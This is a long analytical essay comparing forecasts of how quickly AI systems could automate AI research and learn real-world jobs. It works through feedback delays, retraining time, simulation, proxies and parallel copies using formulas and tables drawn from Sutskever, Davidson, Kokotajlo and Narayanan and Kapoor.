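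This plan depends on better generalisation than current models have. Sutskever describes one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. Companies train them on huge numbers of similar problems, and what they learn doesn't carry over well to other work. SSI is looking for a different method, but Sutskever did not describe one in the interview.

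Sutskever expects models to learn before a task is finished by using a value function, which predicts partway through how well the task will turn out. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, a model that abandons an approach after 1,000 steps could learn right away that it shouldn't have chosen that approach. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had found such predictions hard to learn. Sutskever thought deep learning could manage it, but said that a value function only makes learning faster and doesn't make anything new possible.

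A value function, like the surrogate index, is a proxy that developers can build only from cases whose outcomes are already known. It could therefore save the most time in jobs with a long history of similar cases.

Patel again suggested that copies could learn every job at once and merge the results. Sutskever agreed that this might lead to very rapid economic growth, but said the speed was hard to predict because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. He expects companies to specialise. For example, one might build up so much experience in litigation that competitors wouldn't want to start from scratch. Patel objected that a single company could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but his intuition was still that it wouldn't happen.

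If he is right, each company would have less experience to merge. Ten companies with 1,000 copies each would gather as much in total as one company with 10,000, but each could learn directly from only a tenth of it. Sutskever also expects diminishing returns from copying a researcher, since a team benefits from people who think differently.

### Automating research first

Tom Davidson's 2026 essay for Forethought puts the real-world learning last. He divides future progress into three phases:

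1. Companies continue to scale up AI until it can match humans at AI research. At that point, a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.
2. AI systems improve their own software faster and faster, with little growth in hardware. Davidson calls this a software intelligence explosion.
3. The improved systems learn thousands of jobs across the economy from data about each one.

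Real-world feedback causes little delay in the second phase, because the job is AI research and the company can watch its systems do it. Davidson expects two other data problems. First, models learned today's techniques from millions of human-written explanations and examples, but when AI systems invent a new technique, they may have only a few papers about it and understand it poorly. Second, once AI systems are better than human experts, they will have no experts left to learn from and will have to produce better examples by thinking for longer.

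He thinks these problems slow every step but still allow later steps to be faster than earlier ones. For example, a four-month stage might take six months, and a later one-month stage might take one and a half. He would be surprised if the whole explosion took more than twice as long.

One reader of the essay commented that AI systems may need to learn from as few examples as people do before an explosion can begin, because good research judgement has to keep up with a constantly changing field. In that case, they could not rely on the explosion to give them that ability. Davidson argues that AI systems can match human researchers without this ability, because they would be far more numerous, faster and better informed. Humans would continue to do the parts of research where there is little data.

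### Four months of recordings

For the third phase, Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras:

1,000 people × 4 months ÷ 12 = 333 years of work experience

He rounds this to 300 years. If a person needs five years to learn a job, the recordings would contain 67 times as much experience, so an algorithm could be 67 times less sample-efficient than a person and still have enough data to learn it.

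Today's algorithms may fall far short of that. Forethought estimates that a language model learns from between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If a model needed 100,000 times as much experience to learn a job, five years would become 500,000 years, and the 1,000 people would have to record for 500 years. The real gap is probably smaller, because a trained model doesn't start each job from nothing. But the four-month estimate still depends on the second phase producing a much better algorithm. Davidson expects this to come from some combination of better training methods, synthetic data, entirely new approaches and in-context learning, in which a model learns from information in its input while its weights stay fixed. In-context learning would also remove the training step from each cycle, so most of the remaining time would be spent waiting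 for feedback.

The length of the recording period matters as well as the total amount recorded. In four months, or about 120 days, a result that takes 90 days will appear only for actions taken in the first 30. The recordings would then link about 83 years of experience to its results. They would contain no results for decisions that take a year to judge, and adding more people would not change this. Old company records could fill some of the gap because they show what happened after earlier decisions, but they would help less if the AI system acted in ways that people hadn't tried.

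Davidson notes that some skills are specific to a single role, so an AI system would have to shadow the one person who has them. He worries more that companies will refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. An AI company could pay the owner more than the data is worth to them, perhaps in shares, or train a private model that only the owner may use. A private model would learn more slowly than one trained on everyone's data.

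Even a generous offer for companies' data might fail, because each company may gain by holding out. In Davidson's example, three companies in the sandwich industry earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company can demand $4 because nobody can do without it. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and he expects competition to make refusal difficult once one company in an industry has adopted AI. He guesses that, a year after the software explosion, AI will be able to do most of the work in competitive industries.

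### How much retraining slows an explosion

Davidson studied another part of the cycle, training time, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training a leading AI system took about three months at the time. If every software improvement has to wait for a new training run, progress might not be able to speed up very much.

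He starts with a model that economists use for technological progress. In its standard form, it is:

growth rate of software = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

- **S** is the efficiency of AI software, or how much a given amount of computation achieves.
- **L** is the amount of research effort.
- **λ** sets how much extra effort speeds up progress.
- **β** sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.
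- **c** is a constant.

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of their software doubles the amount of research they can do. L is then proportional to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to:

S^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Its pace then doubles after every N doublings of software efficiency, where N = 1 ÷ (λ − β). Davidson's median for N is about five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

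Retraining adds a second step to each cycle:

cycle time = research time + training time

Five doublings of software efficiency halve the research time. A company can then halve the training time with one more doubling, by training an equally capable model with half the computation instead of training a better one. The pace of the whole cycle therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, which requires 20% more software progress. If a single doubling were enough to halve the research time, retraining would raise the total from one doubling to two, which requires twice as much software progress.

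### The spreadsheet version

Forethought's spreadsheet begins with a system that has just automated AI research after a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. The company then spends half of that computing power on research and half on continual retraining. If C is the computing power and E is the total effective training computation, E grows at the rate:

dE/dt = (C ÷ 2) × S

S starts at 1, and the AI systems' productivity rises in proportion to E. In the version without retraining, all the computation goes to research, and better software immediately makes the AI systems more productive.

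Davidson's worked example shows where the delay comes from. C is 10²⁷ FLOP a day, and S rises from 1 to 4 in the first 60 days. If S averages about 2 over that time, retraining adds:

60 × 0.5 × 10²⁷ × 2 = 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This brings E to 1.6 × 10²⁹. Software has become four times as efficient, but the AI systems are only 1.6 times as productive, because most of their training used the old software. In the note's text, productivity has risen a hundredfold after 200 days, but the figure in its table is 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, only a 13-fold increase.

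The spreadsheet calculates how long it takes for software efficiency to become infinite. That can't happen in reality, but it provides a common end point for comparing the versions:

| N | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The first column is close to what the growth equation predicts. If software efficiency initially doubles every T months, it becomes infinite after N × T ÷ ln 2 months. For N = 3 and T = 1.2, this is 5.2 months.

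Retraining makes the explosion take a little over three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it takes 30 days. These delays are much larger than the 20% delay in the simpler analysis, which assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. The spreadsheet instead starts when software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025, while training runs are still long. This starting point is more realistic the more suddenly AI automates research.

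Davidson calls the work a rough research note. It leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and tools, and these could make an explosion faster. The delay could be much longer if companies couldn't divide training among enough chips.

### Delays that software can't shorten

In Davidson's model, retraining slows the explosion without stopping it because better software also makes training faster. Customers don't respond sooner when software improves. If each new generation of AI has to wait for real results from the one before, the cycle has a third part:

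cycle time = research time + training time + feedback delay

Suppose research and training take 12 months for the first generation and half as long for each one after that, while the feedback delay stays at three months.

| Generation | Months without the delay | Months with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Total | 23.25 | 38.25 |

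Any number of generations fits into 24 months without the delay, but with it ten generations take 54 months and the pace can never exceed four a year. The fixed delay hardly matters at first but eventually takes up almost the whole cycle.

Davidson's conclusion about retraining therefore doesn't carry over to work with slow results, but that doesn't refute his forecast for AI research. An AI company gets most of its research results from experiments on its own chips, and more efficient software can shorten many of those experiments. For other jobs, the more efficient algorithm that he expects the explosion to produce might need only four cycles a year.

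### When mistakes are expensive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect real-world feedback to have a much larger effect. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Organisations hold a lot of unwritten knowledge that an AI system can learn only by working in them. Companies also have to expand slowly where mistakes can hurt people. In their example of self-driving cars, a company starts with a small service, and a good safety record gives it the data and permission to grow.

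Safety testing can limit the number of copies as well as the number of cycles. To be 95% confident that a new version of its car causes a serious accident on no more than one trip in a million, a company would need about three million trips in a row without a serious accident. At 20 trips per car per day, that would take 100 cars about four years and 10,000 cars only 15 days. But using 10,000 cars would mean putting an unproven version into all of them, which is the risk the company wants to avoid.

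This argument is strongest for work such as driving and medicine. A mistake in a draft report or a piece of test software usually does little harm, so a company could release many copies of an AI system at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about unwritten knowledge also applies to office work, but there they disagree with Davidson mainly about how quickly an AI system could learn such knowledge.

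### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed several times, mostly for reasons unrelated to learning from deployment. In April 2026, he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). This milestone is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder, and a company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both forecasters had been surprised by how quickly coding agents improved, and now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half.

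Kokotajlo did not give a new date for learning on the job. In 2025 he argued that it would follow within a year of the superhuman coder, so a median of mid-2028 for the slightly easier milestone suggests that his original date of late 2028 may have moved slightly later.

In AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the forecasters added a method based on "uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

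months remaining = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest after correcting for one unusually strong model, it would take 15 months.

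In the same update, the group changed its takeoff model to simulate the training run needed to put software improvements into a new AI system, which is the delay Davidson had studied. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also sets a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for sequential steps the model may have missed.

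The model still has no separate term for data and instead assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data properly would push his dates back a little. Many of the other numbers are judgement calls. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which documents an earlier version, describes only some of the numbers as based on evidence and the rest as intuitive guesses.

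*AI 2027* expected research taste to lag behind coding because of slow feedback. Halstead cites some new evidence on research taste from P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results show Claude Opus 5 matching human experts on tasks with checkable answers. These results made him expect automated coding sooner. They are weaker evidence about research whose value takes years to become clear, because such work is hard to turn into a test.

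The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it down. In its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments don't act, compared with December 2027 in *AI 2027*. The group presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation for governments, not a prediction.

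### The assumptions side by side

The forecasters stated the assumptions in this table themselves, except where an entry is marked as inferred.

| Forecast | Cycle time | Copies | Proxies | Transfer | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patel:** learning on the job by 2032, at even odds | Days to weeks, as for a human employee (inferred) | One model merges what all its copies learn | Everyday feedback from colleagues and customers (inferred) | Matters less, because copies practise in the real job (inferred) | Equal to a person's |
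| **Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*:** learning on the job by the end of 2028, at even odds | Weekly updates, then daily | Hundreds of thousands | Scores from simulated tasks and AI research | From simulation and AI research to all cognitive work (inferred) | Improves quickly, but needs 4,000 times the brain's computation in September 2027 |
| **Sutskever:** human-like learner in 5 to 20 years | Trial and error in each job, with no figure given | Companies specialise, so experience stays divided | Value functions give earlier feedback | Much better than in today's models | About equal to a person's, then better |
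| **Davidson:** most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion | About four months to collect data for a job | 1,000 people record each job | Recordings of human work stand in for the AI's own results (inferred) | Learning algorithms transfer well, trained networks poorly | At least equal to a person's |
| **Narayanan and Kapoor:** economic transformation over decades | Months or years where mistakes are costly (inferred) | Few until a system has proved safe (inferred) | Benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness at work | Limited by knowledge that nobody has written down | No figure; a better learner would still need access to each workplace (inferred) |

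## Which assumptions change the estimate most?

The forecasters disagree about several assumptions at once, so their dates alone can't show which one matters most. A simple formula makes it possible to change one assumption at a time. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

time to competence = sequential rounds still needed × time per round

Suppose an AI system is learning a job in which every real outcome takes 90 days to appear. In each round, it acts, receives the results and improves. The formula leaves out training and release time and assumes that each round starts only after the previous one has finished. If the system needs 1,000 rounds, learning the job takes 90,000 days, or about 247 years.

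| Change from the baseline | Rounds | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 days | 247 years |
| A one-day proxy captures half the gain per round | 2,000 | 1 day | 5.5 years |
| Simulation supplies 99% of the learning | 10 | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| The system learns enough in five rounds | 5 | 90 days | 1.2 years |

Each change shortens the baseline by a factor of 45 to 200. The simulation estimate is especially sensitive to small errors. If simulation supplies 98% of the learning instead of 99%, the number of real rounds doubles and the total rises to 4.9 years. At 90%, the total rises to 25 years. If the proxy captures 40% of the gain instead of 50%, the total rises only from 5.5 to 6.8 years.

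### How many rounds a job needs

Nobody has measured how many 90-day rounds a real job needs, so the baseline of 1,000 is a guess. It is close to what some simulated training has used. R1-Zero, for example, went through 650 update cycles, which would take 160 years at 90 days each.

*The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar calculation. If results come one after another, a thousand take 42 days at an hour each, 2.7 years at a day each and 82 years at a month each. A million take 114 years even at an hour each. The paper treats a million results as a low estimate of what purely data-driven methods need, based on systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned from about 4.9 million games. But such systems make many attempts at once. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts in 650 rounds, so the figures for a thousand results are the better guide.

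Rozanov and colleagues also point to a model that learned competition mathematics from 817 examples but needed over 12,000 training steps. They argue that so many steps would take too long if feedback were slow. But a model can reuse stored examples, so only rounds that need fresh results add to the delay.

Better algorithms can greatly reduce that number. Matsushima and colleagues report that ME-TRPO, an earlier method for training simulated robots, used 100 to 300 deployments, while their own method needed five to ten. At 90 days per deployment, ME-TRPO would take 25 to 74 years and the newer method 1.2 to 2.5 years. Older methods limited to the same few deployments often made almost no progress. On mathematics problems, the μ-GRPO method needed only four rounds. Five rounds is therefore realistic for some narrow tasks with instant scoring, but still a guess for a whole job.

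Human knowledge can help too. Rozanov and colleagues asked models to write fast programs for AI chips and added instructions for whichever stage had failed, such as compiling the program or getting the right answer. This raised the share of correct programs from 21% to 33% for one model, but only from 22% to 23% for another with extra training in coding. They didn't vary the feedback delay, so we can't tell from this experiment whether such instructions matter more when results are slow.

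The number of rounds also depends on what counts as competence. *EdgeBench* (2026), a test from the Chinese company ByteDance, gives AI agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and office work. The agents submit work, get feedback and try again, while their weights stay fixed. Their average best score after t hours follows this curve:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

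S_max is the highest attainable score, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the curve is. With S_max = 55, t_mid = 0.82 hours and β = 1, the formula matches all six published averages for Claude Opus 4.8 to within 0.3 points, from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after 12.

On this curve, reaching 99% of the highest score takes 11 times as long as reaching 90%. If a job with 90-day rounds followed the same pattern and took 1,000 rounds to reach 99%, the system would reach 90% after 91 rounds, or 22 years. A simulator that took it to 90% would save those 91 rounds, but the other 909 would still take 224 years. To leave ten real rounds, simulation would have to take the system to 98.99%. Applying the curve to such a job is speculative, because the curve describes averages over many tasks and runs that mostly lasted 12 hours.

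### What extra copies change

More copies make each round more informative, so fewer rounds are needed, down to a minimum. Suppose the baseline system collects only a tenth of the critical batch size in each round. By the formula from McCandlish and colleagues, 100 times as many copies would cut 1,000 rounds to 100, or 25 years. Another hundredfold increase would cut the number only to 91, or 22 years. Huang and colleagues proved that for tasks that happen in stages, the minimum can't be a fixed number without further assumptions.

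Running more robots or model copies in parallel can help, but it doesn't always replace a longer run. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a study of 96 robots, found that larger fleets generally did better when each robot collected data for the same length of time. In an *EdgeBench* experiment on 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 when the researchers kept the best of six separate two-hour attempts. Six copies could make those attempts in two hours, but they would still score 6.9 points lower than the continuous run because no attempt could build on another.

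Copies can replace most of the waiting when the goal is to find one good answer. With k copies, a total time B and a feedback delay τ, Rozanov and colleagues calculate the number of possible attempts as:

M = k × B ÷ τ

If each of M attempts independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^M. Suppose p is one in 10,000 and each result takes 90 days. One copy has about a 0.04% chance of success in a year, while 10,000 copies have a 98% chance. This formula fits a search for a chemical recipe, which everyone can use once one copy has found it. It fits less well when a system has to learn a skill step by step.

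### Starting new rounds before old ones finish

Suppose the system instead starts new projects every day and, after the first 90 days, updates daily on 90-day-old data. Let r be the value of such an update compared with one based on fresh data. The total is then about:

90 + 1,000 ÷ r days

| Value of an update from old data | Total |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 years |
| 10% | 28 years |
| 1/90, or about 1% | 247 years |

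Overlapping rounds could therefore save almost as much time as good simulation, or none. In the pessimistic case, the pattern that Song and colleagues found would hold for a lag of 90 versions, and each update could be only about 1/90 as large. The μ-GRPO result on mathematics problems is more encouraging. Neither experiment used real work with a 90-day delay, so r could be almost anywhere in this range.

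Jackson and colleagues say older data would make Composer's training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Overlapping also requires 90 sets of projects to run at once. It does little for a system that learns in five large steps if each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### When several assumptions fail together

If simulation leaves ten rounds and a one-day proxy captures half the gain from each, the system needs 20 one-day rounds. The formula then gives 20 days, but a single real outcome takes 90 days to observe, so nobody could yet know whether the system had learned the job.

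The estimate is also much less certain than it looks, because a poor simulator often comes with a poor proxy. In this example, a good simulator supplies 99% of the learning and a poor one 50%, while a good proxy captures half the gain per round and a poor one 2%:

| | Good proxy | Poor proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Good simulator | 20 days | 1.4 years |
| Poor simulator | 2.7 years | 68 years |

Suppose the simulator and the proxy each have an even chance of being good. If their qualities are independent, there is a 25% chance that both are poor. If they are always good or poor together, that chance rises to 50%, and the average time rises from 18 to 34 years. The chance of the shortest time, 20 days, also doubles.

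Developers often build the simulator and the proxy from the same knowledge, so errors in the two can add up. A company that doesn't know why customers leave after three months can't put those reasons into a simulated customer or an early score. The study of simulated customers by Zhou and colleagues found such errors. The models were both too cooperative and too generous in their ratings, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. An automatic check of the company's database didn't solve the problem, because its results were only weakly related to how people judged the service.

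However, a model that imitates customers badly can still be a relatively good judge. Of the 16 models in the study's main results, Claude 3 Haiku had the least human-like communication style, but its ratings were the closest to people's. Developers may therefore be able to make the errors less correlated by using different models or data to simulate customers and to score the results.

### Four kinds of work

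The 90-day delay is realistic for some jobs and far too long for others. The times per round for computer use and running a business are assumptions, while the other two come from actual projects:

| Work | Time per round | Time for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Code editing | 5 hours | 7 months |
| Computer use | 2 hours | 83 days |
| Laboratory science | 20 days | 55 years |
| Running a business | 90 days | 247 years |

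In code editing, a developer could complete 1,000 live rounds in seven months without the model's shortcuts. Simulation and quick proxies also have the most support here, because a computer can run the code and users soon react to it. Some technical work is even faster to check. Rozanov and colleagues estimate that testing a program for an AI chip takes two to 30 minutes, so 1,000 rounds would take 33 hours to three weeks. But these figures cover only faults that tests or users reveal quickly. Learning to write code that is still easy to maintain next year could take as long as learning to run a business.

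Simulation is also plausible for computer use when the task involves only software, such as copying figures from one program to another. It might supply 99% of the learning for such a task, though nobody has measured the share. A share that high is much less plausible when the agent also has to deal with customers. *EdgeBench* leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is visual, especially operating programs through their on-screen controls, so its learning curves provide little evidence about computer use.

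Some evidence from laboratory science suggests that a few rounds can be enough. In the protein project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 needed only three rounds to set a new record once it had its tools and the earlier paper. However, it was searching for one good recipe and started from published results. Other experiments can be slower. Rozanov and colleagues estimate that feedback from chemical synthesis takes between an hour and several weeks. They doubt that simulation can remove such delays, because developers need real results to build an accurate simulator. If each result takes a week, collecting thousands or millions of them may be impractical. This is less of a problem where a laboratory can run thousands of tests at once than where each test needs its own expensive equipment.

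Of the assumptions about running a business, the one about proxies has the best evidence. In one company, the surrogate index successfully predicted how a particular kind of decision affected revenue after 18 months, but it relied on past outcomes. This falls far short of showing that a one-day proxy can capture half of what a manager needs to learn. There is no comparable evidence that simulation can supply 99% of the learning, or that an AI system can learn to run a company in five rounds.

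### Where the forecasters differ

Kokotajlo and Reed disagree mainly about simulation. The schedule in *AI 2027* leaves time for only three 90-day rounds in a row, so for a job that needs 1,000 rounds, practice in simulation and AI research would have to supply 99.7% of the learning. Reed thinks simulation can't supply nearly that much. But he also thinks the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years, which is time for only about 200 rounds in a row. These two views fit together only if a job needs far fewer than 1,000 rounds or real-world rounds overlap.

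Narayanan and Kapoor expect long rounds and few copies wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The number of rounds matters more for Patel, Sutskever and Davidson, because each expects AI systems to learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs. Davidson's guess of a year for competitive industries leaves time for four 90-day rounds.

Patel and Davidson are both unsure how much progress developers have made towards such a learner. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel suggests models have improved mainly because they train on more and better data, and training may not have become much more sample-efficient. Davidson writes for Forethought that the trend is unclear and that he doesn't know whether training from scratch will ever match people. Even so, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*,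 he and other optimists expect a solution to come quickly, partly because humans show that it is possible.

*EdgeBench* provides some evidence for rapid progress in learning without weight updates. It measured how many points each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because the models made similar first attempts on them. The gain was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, and the overall trend was that it doubled roughly every three months. If the number of rounds needed for a job halved at the same rate, it would fall from 1,000 to five in about 23 months.

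That extrapolation is very uncertain. A model that gains twice as many points in two hours doesn't necessarily need half as many rounds to become competent. The agents could also test much of their work immediately, so they had many chances to correct themselves in that time. Broader training may have taught the newer models better ways to approach unfamiliar tasks, which would explain the trend even if Patel is right that training itself hasn't become much more efficient.
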